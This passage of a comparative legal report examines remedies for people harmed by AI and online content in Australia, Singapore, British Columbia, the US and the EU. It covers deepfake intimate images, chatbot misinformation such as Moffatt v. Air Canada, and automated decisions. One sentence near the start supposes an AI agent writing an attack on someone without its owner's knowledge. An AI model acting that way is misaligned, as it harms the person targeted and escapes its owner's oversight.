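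Because the scheme requires intention, it suits cases where a person uses AI to torment someone, but it offers little to people harmed by an AI system's factual errors. When Google's AI Overview wrongly identified Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, no one had set out to harm him. An Australian in his position would probably fail the test however serious the damage, unless somebody maliciously reposted the summary. The victim of an attack that an AI agent wrote without its owner's knowledge would probably fail it too.

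Defamation was nevertheless the largest category of adult complaints in 2024–25, with 1,279. eSafety can still pass on a complaint that falls below the threshold if the material seems to break the platform's own rules. In 2024–25 it sent 218 complaint notifications about adult abuse, by the annual report's count, and nearly 79% led to removal. It also sent 44 statutory "service provider notifications" about material that did meet the threshold, and 66% of those led to removal. Together, the two kinds of notification led to roughly 200 removals from 3,642 complaints, or one for every 18.

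### Singapore's Online Safety Commission

Singapore's commission opened on 29 June 2026 under the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025. The Ministry of Law describes the procedure in *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). For now the commission handles five harms: online harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The government will add eight more in stages, including the publication of false material and abuse of "inauthentic material", which would cover deepfakes that are not sexual. Until then, a victim of a synthetic nude can use the commission, but someone in MacIsaac's position in Singapore cannot.

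A victim of harassment or stalking has to report the content to the platform first, and can go to the commission if the platform has not responded adequately within 24 hours. Victims of intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse and doxxing can go directly to the commission, presumably because a day's delay does the most damage in those cases. Reporting is free. A parent can file for a child, and anyone can file for a victim with the victim's written authorisation.

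The commissioner can act if there is "reason to suspect" that online harm has occurred, a much lower standard than a claimant must meet in court. The commissioner can therefore order content taken down before any dispute over the facts is resolved. This works better for nude images than for harassment, where the same words may be a joke between friends or a threat.

The commissioner can issue orders, called directions, to the person who posted the content, the administrator of the group or page where it appeared, or the platform. A direction can require a platform to disable access to a post or restrict an account. Ignoring a direction is a crime, whereas in Australia ignoring a removal notice carries a civil penalty. Directions to administrators are useful when the person who runs a chat group is easier to find than its members.

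In Singapore, a victim who is considering a civil suit can also ask the commission for information that identifies the poster. She must ask within 12 months of the harm or of the day she learned of it, whichever is later, and may use the information only for the purpose she stated. eSafety can also compel services to hand over users' identities, and gave 83 notices of that kind in 2024–25 across all its schemes, but it collects the details for its own investigations. Singapore's version is more useful to someone whose attacker is anonymous, because without a name she cannot sue the attacker under the civil claims that the same Act created.

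Anyone eligible who disagrees with a decision can ask the commissioner to reconsider it within 14 days, free of charge. They then have another 14 days to appeal to an independent panel for S$200. The first panel has six members from fields including law and clinical psychology. Victims whose reports the commissioner rejects can use both routes, so the commission's decision on who counts as a victim is not final.

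Singapore's Online Safety Commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment (Sardar 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). In a country of about six million people, that is some 80 reports per million residents in two months, almost exactly the rate at which Australians complain to eSafety about intimate images, cyberbullying and adult cyber-abuse combined. People therefore began using the new office quickly. The commissioner, Francis Ng, called some of the material "very, very disturbing" and discussed a sextortion case that involved AI (Zachariah 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*).

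More than 90% of the reports that the commission referred to platforms have been resolved. Like eSafety's success rate, this figure covers only the cases that reached that stage, and the commission has not published how many of the 500 did. It is also unclear whether "resolved" always means that the content was removed. Two months is a short trial, and the platforms knew that a new regulator was watching.

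### Platforms that refuse and posts that vanish

Both commissioners depend heavily on platforms choosing to cooperate. Cooperation is efficient, but ACMA and eSafety describe growing resistance from some international platforms, which they link to political conditions and to cuts in safety teams and policies. For example, after 44 service provider notifications about adult abuse, platforms left the material up in about a third of cases, even though it met a very high legal threshold. eSafety issued six removal notices for adult abuse in the same year, so it sometimes went further, but it is not clear that it did so every time a platform refused.

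A removal notice has little effect on pornography sites that hide where they are hosted, whatever powers the statute gives eSafety, so it has to look for a hosting company or search engine that will act instead.

A message on Snapchat or a story on Instagram may vanish before an investigator opens the complaint, leaving the commissioner with nothing to remove and, unless the victim took a screenshot, possibly no evidence. Other people may still have saved copies. eSafety sees disappearing content most often in cyberbullying, where children tend to assume that a vanishing message can do no lasting harm. Identity disclosure is more useful in these cases than any takedown power, because a victim can still sue a named person over a post that no longer exists.

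A victim who has lost wages or paid for therapy has to seek compensation elsewhere, though a commissioner's file might help if they sue later. In a case brought by eSafety, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Anthony Rotondo in September 2025 to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of prominent Australian women. The penalty went to the state, not to the women.

### When a request becomes an order

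The informal method worries people concerned about free speech, as well as victims. A poster can challenge a formal removal notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews Australian government decisions. If eSafety sends an informal alert and the platform voluntarily deletes the post, there may be no decision to challenge. Nobody applied to eSafety's internal review scheme in 2024–25, as one would expect if posters almost never receive formal notices.

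In 2024 Celine Baumgarten posted a video on X that criticised a queer club at a Melbourne primary school. eSafety alerted X through the portal that X keeps for legal requests, and X hid the post from users in Australia. Baumgarten went to the tribunal, where eSafety argued that it had only passed on a complaint. In early 2025 the tribunal held that the alert was in substance a removal notice, so Baumgarten could have it reviewed. eSafety appealed to the Federal Court.

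The tribunal's reasoning concerned what eSafety had sent and how X would have understood it, so it does not make every email from a regulator an order. But calling a request "informal" does not settle whether it is one. eSafety has since renamed its informal requests "complaint notifications" to make clear that they do not direct platforms to act, according to its *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act*. Its practice in adult cases has changed more than its terminology.

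| Adult cyber-abuse | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaints received** | 2,644 | 3,263 | 3,642 | 2,666 |
| **Informal notifications** | 601 | 382 | 219 | 5 |
| **Statutory notifications to providers** | 0 | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| **Removal notices** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

eSafety attributes its greater use of statutory notifications to a wish for clarity and effectiveness, and informal notifications were already falling before the ruling. Still, the near-disappearance of the informal kind in the second half of 2025 looks like a response to *Baumgarten*. The cost falls on complainants. Statutory notifications are for material that meets the threshold, so a person whose complaint falls just below it has lost most of the informal help she might once have had. eSafety sent 263 notifications of both kinds about adult abuse in 2024–25 and 62 in the next six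 months, less than half the earlier rate, while complaints rose by nearly half.

The tribunal was probably right. A regulator that can fine a company should have to answer for the requests it makes of that company, and it might ask for too much when the material is an insult or an unpopular opinion. The argument is much weaker for intimate images, where a mistaken removal does almost no harm to public debate. eSafety has continued to handle those mainly through informal requests, with 574 informal notifications and eight statutory ones in the same six months.

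Critics sometimes suspect that officials use such schemes to silence people who criticise them. Between January 2022 and June 2025, eSafety sent 1,418 complaint notifications about adult abuse, of which 80 (under 6%) followed complaints from people who used a government email address. Some of those people may have been public servants who faced real abuse. The figures would miss an official who complained from a private account.

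### What the Digital Duty of Care law changes

Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The law requires online services, including games, apps and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt. It takes effect in a year and replaces the industry codes that services now follow (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). Low-risk services are exempt, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, gave a café's website as an example.

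The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Digital duty of care for Australia* (May 2026) described the duty as an addition to the complaint schemes, which remain in place. It also proposed linking the two, so that a service's record of obeying removal notices would be considered in deciding whether it had met its duty. The duty could fill the gap that the Grok episode exposed in eSafety's codes, which cannot stop a service from generating sexual images of adults. If the final text counts undressing adults in images as a serious harm, eSafety could ask why a service allows it at all.

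The law also changes how individual complaints work. The September draft, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), sets out the details. Parliament later amended the bill, but the contents of the November report, the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), list the same groups of takedown powers. Under the draft, these powers were to start the day after royal assent, a year before the duty of care.

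In cases of cyberbullying and online abuse of adults, the draft cuts the time a victim must wait after complaining to the platform from 48 hours to 24. eSafety can waive the requirement to complain if the platform has no working complaints process or if complaining would put the victim at risk of further harm. If someone reposts material within six months of a removal notice, eSafety can issue another notice without a fresh complaint to the platform, even if the repost is a cropped version or a screenshot.

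Two further powers matter more for synthetic intimate images. eSafety could order a search engine to stop linking to a picture within 24 hours, which would help when a site ignores all demands to remove it. It could also order app stores and search engines to remove nudify apps, links to them and ads for them. The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice about nudify apps is 6,000 penalty units, 12 times the current maximum for leaving up an intimate image.

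Under the draft, eSafety can order a search engine to drop a link only after it has issued a removal notice for the picture itself. It has issued 22 such notices for intimate images in four and a half years. Unless eSafety issues formal notices much more often, or makes them a routine first step towards an order to the search engine, the new power will go unused in most cases. The repost rule has the same limit.

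The nudify power applies to an app or website whose predominant purpose is making fake nudes, or whose users predominantly use it that way. It doesn't cover ordinary photo editors, so it avoids the over-breadth that critics see in Minnesota's ban. It also doesn't cover general chatbots such as Grok, so any action against them would have to come through the duty of care.

The change victims may notice most is a late addition to the law, a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach their duty. In early November, more than 80 community organisations and academics asked for a right to compensation in an open letter, described in The Point's *Australians should be able to sue platforms over online harm* (2026). The government agreed to the right to sue because it needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. The deal also raised the maximum fine to A$109 million or up to 5% of global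 revenue, and the law provides for an external complaints body as a quicker alternative to court. According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), people will be able to claim damages for harm from AI services as well as from social media.

To use the right, a claimant would have to prove that the service failed in its duty to manage a risk, which is harder than proving that a picture exists. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes the likely claims as ones for recognised psychological harm, which normally means a diagnosable condition. Humiliation and lost working hours, the main injuries of the South Carolina woman whom Grok depicted undressed, might not be enough. The external complaints body could be more useful to someone like her if it can award money and does not require a diagnosis.

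Technology companies and their allies object most to private lawsuits. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that a private right to sue would lead to frivolous suits. They also thought the bill's definitions were too broad and its enforcement powers threatened encryption. The worry about lawsuits is fair, because no court has yet interpreted the new duty. But the losing side in Australia normally has to pay the other side's costs, which should deter many weak claims.

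Free-speech critics object more to the duty of care than to individual takedowns. *Coalition opposes Labor’s Digital Duty of Care bill in its current form*, the opposition's joint statement by Henderson, Taylor and Canavan, argued that the draft left too much power with the communications minister and protected journalism too little. The American ambassador, David Brat, predicted that vaguely defined harms and fines of up to 5% of revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech. That incentive is real and resembles the one the Take It Down Act creates. The tribunal can review a removal notice, which names a specific item, but a poster has much less to contest when a platform quietly adjusts its filters to satisfy a general duty.

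The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, which is due only months after the duty is to begin.

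## What can a tribunal order, and how much can it award?

A tribunal can make binding orders for payment, while a commissioner can have a picture removed but cannot make anyone pay the person in it. The most useful example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which decided an early case about a chatbot's bad advice. Since 2024 it has also heard claims about intimate images, including those made with AI.

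### Filing a claim online

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 and now receives about 8,800 claims a year, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Most are small claims, for up to C$5,000. A claimant starts with a free online questionnaire that gives legal information and leads to the right form. Only a quarter of its uses in 2024–25 led to a claim. The tribunal thinks many people solved the problem themselves, though some may have given up.

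In an ordinary claim, the parties first negotiate online, and then a case manager tries to help them agree. If they cannot, an independent tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence. The member can ask questions and accept evidence that a court would exclude, but the claimant still has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. The parties don't need lawyers. People with low incomes can ask the tribunal to waive its fees, and the loser normally reimburses the winner's fees.

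The tribunal's order has the same force as a court's own orders once a party files it with the court. A respondent who ignores a claim therefore risks an enforceable order, because the tribunal member can assume that an absent respondent is liable. Default and non-compliance decisions ended 22% of small claims in 2024–25.

The process is cheap but no longer quick. The average length of a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022–23 to 277 days in 2024–25 because claims grew faster than the tribunal's budget. Small claims took 250 days on average.

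### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a passenger who had already travelled could get the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reduction after travel.

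Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt then claimed C$880 at the tribunal without a lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

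Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, and that it was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the right answer was one click away, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website over another or check them against each other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

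Air Canada's remaining arguments failed because it had not produced documents. It relied on terms in its tariff, the airline's standard conditions, but did not supply them. It also denied Moffatt's figure of about C$380 for each reduced fare without offering another. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02, payable within 14 days. By the decision's own figures, two arithmetic errors of C$10 each made the damages C$20 too low. That is too small an error to justify the cost of a court review.

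The lawyer Barry Sookman's article *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step, since earlier cases concerned automated tools that followed pre-programmed rules. The step may be even smaller, because Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked and the tribunal never had to decide how much testing would count as reasonable care. A company that produced its test records and showed a clear warning beside the chat window would have a better defence. Tribunal decisions also do not bind the courts.

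The reasoning applies to few people other than customers. Someone defamed by a chatbot has usually bought nothing from the company and has not relied on the statement. The tribunal also cannot hear claims for libel or slander, so a British Columbian in Ashley MacIsaac's position would have to go to court.

### The Intimate Images Protection Act

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act came into force in January 2024 and lets victims bring three kinds of claim. A protection order requires a poster, platform or search engine to delete an image or stop linking to it. If someone disobeys the order, the victim can ask for an administrative penalty. The penalty is C$500 a day up to C$10,000 for individuals and C$5,000 a day up to C$100,000 for companies, according to CTV News' *B.C. man awarded $5,000 in damages*. Victims can also claim damages when someone shares an image or threatens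 to share it.

The tribunal charges nothing for protection orders and penalty claims. It skips the negotiation stage, and a case manager helps the victim prepare her evidence from the start. A victim who loses is also unlikely to face ruinous costs. The tribunal fined X Corp C$100,000 for hiding a woman's picture only from users in Canada, but in November 2026 it refused her a second penalty. In the same case, X had asked that she pay about US$119,000 in legal fees. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that the tribunal declined, partly because such an order could deter other victims.

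The British Columbia lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *Sharing Someone’s Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* that the Act covers images altered "in any way", and that the person shown need not be recognisable. The provincial government says this includes AI deepfakes. The image must show the person engaged in a sexual act, nude or "nearly nude", or exposing certain body parts.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal had to interpret "nearly nude" in *B.D.S. v. M.W* (2024), its first published damages case. The two men had exchanged photographs in a private chat on X. Two years later, believing that B.D.S. was harassing women online, M.W. sent two of the photographs, which showed B.D.S. in his underwear, to two people to help them identify him. An anonymous account later posted one of them publicly. The tribunal member, Eric Regehr, held that "nearly nude" depends on context as well as clothing.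 Hidden-camera footage of a woman trying on a bikini in a changing room would probably qualify, but a distant shot of her wearing it on a beach probably would not. The photographs of B.D.S. qualified because they were plainly sexual and private. M.W. said he had acted in the public interest, but Regehr answered that a picture of B.D.S.'s face would have been enough to identify him.

On this reading, British Columbia's definition is wider than the American one and could cover the bikini pictures that Grok made. But the claimant must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the image was recorded and when it was shared. This condition is hard to apply to synthetic images, because nobody recorded a private moment and the original may be a photograph the victim posted herself. The government clearly intends the Act to cover deepfakes, so a tribunal member would probably find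 a way to apply it, but *B.D.S.* does not settle how.

The tribunal received 222 claims about intimate images in 2024–25. Australia's eSafety received 6,279 complaints about such images in a year, about 28 times as many, from a population about five times as large. The tribunal's form asks for evidence and argument, which probably puts some people off, and many victims may not know the tribunal exists.

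Of the 148 claims the tribunal closed that year, 102 ended in a final decision and 43 in withdrawal or agreement. The annual figures do not show how many final decisions favoured the victim. The average claim took 58 days and the median 42, far less than other disputes at the tribunal but much longer than a platform's 48-hour deadline. Even if the rate of new views halves only once a week, a picture has had about 98% of its total views after 42 days. A protection order is therefore most useful against sites that ignored earlier requests, and for making the person who shared the picture destroy any copies.

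Most people who come to the Civil Resolution Tribunal want removal. In one month in mid-2026, it received 24 new claims for protection orders and five for damages, according to its monthly statistics.

### From C$5,000 to C$75,000

B.D.S. received C$5,000, then the most the tribunal could award. Regehr listed seven Canadian cases over shared intimate images in which courts awarded C$45,000 to C$85,000 for pain and suffering. In the case closest to B.D.S.'s, the court awarded C$45,000 against a defendant who sent intimate pictures of a job applicant to the police service the applicant hoped to join. By choosing the simpler forum, B.D.S. may have given up most of what a court would have awarded him.

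The province raised the ceiling to C$75,000 on 18 March 2026. According to the Government of British Columbia, the tribunal can now award more than the Provincial Court, whose limit is C$35,000, though victims can still seek any amount in the province's Supreme Court. Four of the seven court awards on Regehr's list were above C$75,000, so the new ceiling would still limit awards in the worst cases. The limit for other small claims remains C$5,000, so a customer who loses C$20,000 by following a chatbot's advice cannot recover it all at the tribunal.

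Awards have varied widely since the change. One woman received C$15,000 after a former partner shared her intimate images and threatened to share more (CTV News, *B.C. woman awarded $15K after ex shared intimate images*). A man who repeatedly posted videos of a near stranger had to pay C$20,000 (Steacy, 2026, *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman’s intimate images*).

In August the tribunal awarded C$50,000 to a woman whose former partner had sent her pictures privately to members of an internet forum. Daily Hive's *'Living in fear'* (2026) describes the case. Twelve of her pictures appeared online, and one post drew more than 30,000 views in about five days. The man denied posting them publicly, but the tribunal held that sending them in private messages counted as distribution. It also treated the harm as worse because strangers had tracked her down on Instagram, even though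 she could not prove that he had revealed her name.

In December the tribunal ordered a man who had shared a woman's images and then demanded money to remove them to pay her the full C$75,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026). The size of an award seems to depend more on the consequences and the defendant's conduct than on the number of pictures.

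### Minimum sums in Singapore and the United States

Singapore lets victims sue in court under statutory torts, which are civil wrongs defined by statute. These torts took effect on 29 June 2026 and for now cover the same five harms as the Online Safety Commission. A victim can sue the person who posted the material, the administrator of a group or page, or the platform. She can do so without going to the commission first, though it can help her identify an anonymous poster.

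The poster is liable for publishing the material. Once the victim sends an administrator or platform an Online Harm Notice, a standard form, the recipient must take reasonable steps within a reasonable time. Larger platforms that the government has named must meet fixed deadlines unless they persuade the court that meeting them was not reasonable. Even without a notice, an administrator can be liable for running a group in a way that facilitates the harm.

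In Singapore, a court that finds for a victim of intimate image abuse must award at least S$5,000 for each image or recording. The Ministry of Law's reason for the minimum is that losses from such images are hard to prove. A victim who has not lost her job or paid for therapy still receives the minimum, and someone who shared 20 pictures owes at least S$100,000.

The American DEFIANCE Act would set much higher sums. Under the bill, a victim of a sexually explicit deepfake could choose fixed damages of US$150,000, or US$250,000 in aggravated cases, instead of proving her loss, and could also recover her lawyer's fees, according to Terms.Law's *DEFIANCE Act*. She would have ten years to sue people who made, distributed or solicited the image, or possessed it intending to distribute it. Including makers matters because British Columbia's Act and Singapore's torts concern sharing, and someone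 may make thousands of fakes without sharing any.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. By July the House of Representatives had not voted on it, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would not make platforms liable, so even if it passes, victims may be able to sue only people who cannot pay.

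### Non-binding decisions in the European Union

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a cheaper but weaker remedy. They can challenge a platform's decision to remove or keep content, or to suspend an account, before an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision, and the body cannot award damages.

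One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It does not cover X, so it could not have helped anyone with the pictures Grok posted there. It also excludes impersonation and child sexual abuse material. It judges content by the platform's own rules.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the Centre made about 10,300 decisions. Users pay nothing, and a decision took 65 days on average. In 72% of decisions the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

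The default decisions inflate the overall rate at which the Centre overturns platforms. That rate was more than three-quarters in the Centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The 2026 figure, counted the same way, is 88%. The 59% figure is a better measure of how often platforms are wrong, though people who appeal probably have stronger cases than average.

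Few of the cases the Centre reviewed resemble a complaint about a synthetic nude. Only 18 involved content that a user had reported as nudity or sexual activity and the platform had left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 11 of them. For harassment and bullying, it overturned 29 of 79. Disputes about account suspensions are far more common. These suspensions often begin with an automated system, so some of the suspended users are victims of a wrong AI decision. The Centre had been able to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes.

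Platforms do not consistently report whether they follow the decisions. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content that platforms had left up, mostly hate speech, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In another case, the Centre found that a video of a newsreader with an AI-generated voice broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April.

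In British Columbia, Air Canada's failure to produce its tariff contributed to its loss in a binding case. A platform that sends nothing to the Appeals Centre also loses, but the decision isn't binding, so losing has little consequence. The Centre's decisions are more useful to people who want evidence of a pattern than to a person who wants one picture removed. The Centre has shared examples with the European Commission for its work on systemic risks.

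### One claim in four systems

Suppose a man uses a former colleague's holiday photographs to make three synthetic nudes of her and posts them on Instagram, and she knows who he is. The table shows what she could obtain in each system.

| | British Columbia | Singapore | United States, if the DEFIANCE Act passes | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forum** | Civil Resolution Tribunal | Court | Federal court | Certified dispute body |
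| **Cost to her** | Nothing for a protection order; a modest fee for damages | Court fees and perhaps a lawyer | Court fees and a lawyer, recoverable if she wins | Nothing |
| **Least award if she wins** | No minimum | S$15,000 | US$150,000, if she chooses the fixed sum | No money |
| **Greatest award** | C$75,000 | No announced ceiling | US$250,000 as a fixed sum, or her proven loss | No money |
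| **If the loser does not comply** | She enforces the order through a court; penalties for ignoring a protection order | She enforces the judgment | She enforces the judgment | Instagram may keep the pictures up |

In British Columbia, the three pictures would count as one claim with a single cap. In Singapore, each picture would add S$5,000 to the minimum. The American fixed sum does not appear to increase with the number of images, but it is large enough that a lawyer might take the case without upfront payment.

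British Columbia looks like the most practical option for most victims. The woman could claim both removal and money there without a lawyer, and the tribunal has already shown it will use its new ceiling on awards. Singapore gives her more certainty about the minimum award and a clearer claim against Instagram if it ignores her notice. In the European Union she could still sue the man under national law, but the dispute body would not help her collect anything.

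None of these routes is designed for a claim against the provider of the tool that made the pictures. Singapore's torts apply to posters, administrators and platforms, and British Columbia allows claims against people and companies that share an image or threaten to. Grok may be an exception because it posted the pictures publicly itself, so a victim could argue that xAI had shared them. That argument would be new, and xAI would reply that the user had asked for the picture.

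### Missing defendants and unpaid awards

A tribunal can award damages only against a named defendant. The person who posted B.D.S.'s picture publicly was never before the tribunal, and B.D.S. recovered only from the man who had leaked it. The woman who won C$50,000 discovered the images in December 2023 but did not learn of her former partner's involvement until April 2026. Finding the person responsible is harder when the images are synthetic, because anyone who has seen a public profile can make a deepfake from it, whereas someone who sent a private photograph to one person has an obvious suspect. A protection order depends less on knowing who is responsible. In *B.D.S.* the tribunal ordered everyone who had shared the images, as well as the platforms, to delete them.

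An award is also worth only what the defendant can pay. If a defendant has US$10,000, an American award of US$150,000 is worth at most US$10,000 to the victim. The man who had to pay C$50,000 had argued that a large award might prevent him from continuing therapy. The tribunal does not collect the money, so if the loser does not pay, the winner has to use the courts' enforcement procedures, such as seizing wages or property. A right to sue a platform that ignored a notice may be worth more than a larger award against an individual, because the platform can pay.

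### Private hearings

Fear of publicity keeps some victims away from court. In the United States, the plaintiffs suing xAI spent months defending their anonymity. British Columbia's Act automatically bans publication of the victim's name, though an adult victim can ask the tribunal to lift the ban. The tribunal does not normally publish decisions about protection orders, and since March 2026 it no longer has to publish decisions about damages.

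An anonymized decision can still be embarrassing. The *B.D.S.* decision describes both photographs in detail because Regehr could not otherwise explain why they were "nearly nude". He also banned publication of M.W.'s name, because M.W. was gay and not fully out, and naming him would have revealed details of his sex life.

Unpublished decisions make the law harder to learn. When the woman won her C$15,000 award, only two decisions had been published under the new ceiling, according to CTV News. A victim deciding whether to ask for C$10,000 or C$60,000, and a defendant deciding whether to settle, need examples. The tribunal could provide them by publishing short anonymous summaries that give the number of images, how far they spread, whether AI made them, and the award.

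## What can an ombudsman do about a decision made by an AI system?

An ombudsman suits cases where the complainant can't see the reasons for a decision, because its investigators collect the decision-maker's records themselves. When a lender's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant usually gets only a short refusal, while the lender's records contain the reasons. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply to show the tribunal. The ombudsman's power to put things right depends on the complainant's rights against the decision-maker, and on whether the decision-maker must obey the ombudsman.

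### Rights against an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 forbids organisations to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Another article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

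The word "solely" left a gap. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, and the bank could say that its own staff made the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

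In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated the customer's credit too low. The Court held that the company behind the check must explain, in terms the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the formula is not enough. One acceptable method is to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

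The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means on most legal grounds, and the old ban survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must still tell the person affected about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

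These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so a lender can avoid them by giving a person real influence over the outcome at the end of the process. Cases where that person has little influence are harder. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, warned in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement, and asked for stronger rules.

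If an organisation ignores these rights, the person affected can complain to the data protection authority, which in Britain is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The authority can order the organisation to comply, but the person has to go to court for compensation.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI products. The complainant doesn't have to be a customer or even the person harmed. For example, anyone could report an app that makes fake nudes, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. If a bank uses the AI system, the authority is normally the national financial regulator.

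The Act gives her few rights after she complains. Complaints "shall be taken into account" in the authority's work, but the Act does not require the authority to decide her case and gives it no power to award her money. The GDPR is stronger because a data protection authority has to report on a complaint within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask a deployer, such as a bank or benefits agency, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and eligibility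 for benefits. The right does not apply to safety systems in critical infrastructure or where EU law already provides an equivalent right.

*EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, points out that the article's main advance on the GDPR is that it also applies when a human took part in the decision. A recruiter who reads the software's ranking and then rejects the lowest candidates would owe them an explanation. The guide also says that a deployer cannot satisfy this duty by referring applicants to the software vendor. It puts the maximum fine for refusing an explanation at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act attaches that fine to a list of duties that does not include Article 86. In most cases the penalty will depend on national law.

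In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not the two complaint rights in Articles 85 and 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only three sections of the Act, none of which contains either article. But one of the delayed sections defines which systems are high-risk, and for recruitment, credit and benefits it starts on 2 December 2027. The most likely reading is that Article 86 has been in force since August 2026 but gives nobody an explanation until the definition applies. An applicant could argue otherwise, but a bank would have the stronger case.

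The wait could be much longer for systems already in use. The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amending regulation, other units of the same model share this exemption. If a vendor sells its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 may have no obligations to its customers under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Until then, the GDPR remains more useful for most applicants.

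| | Which decisions | What the person can get | Who must respond | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
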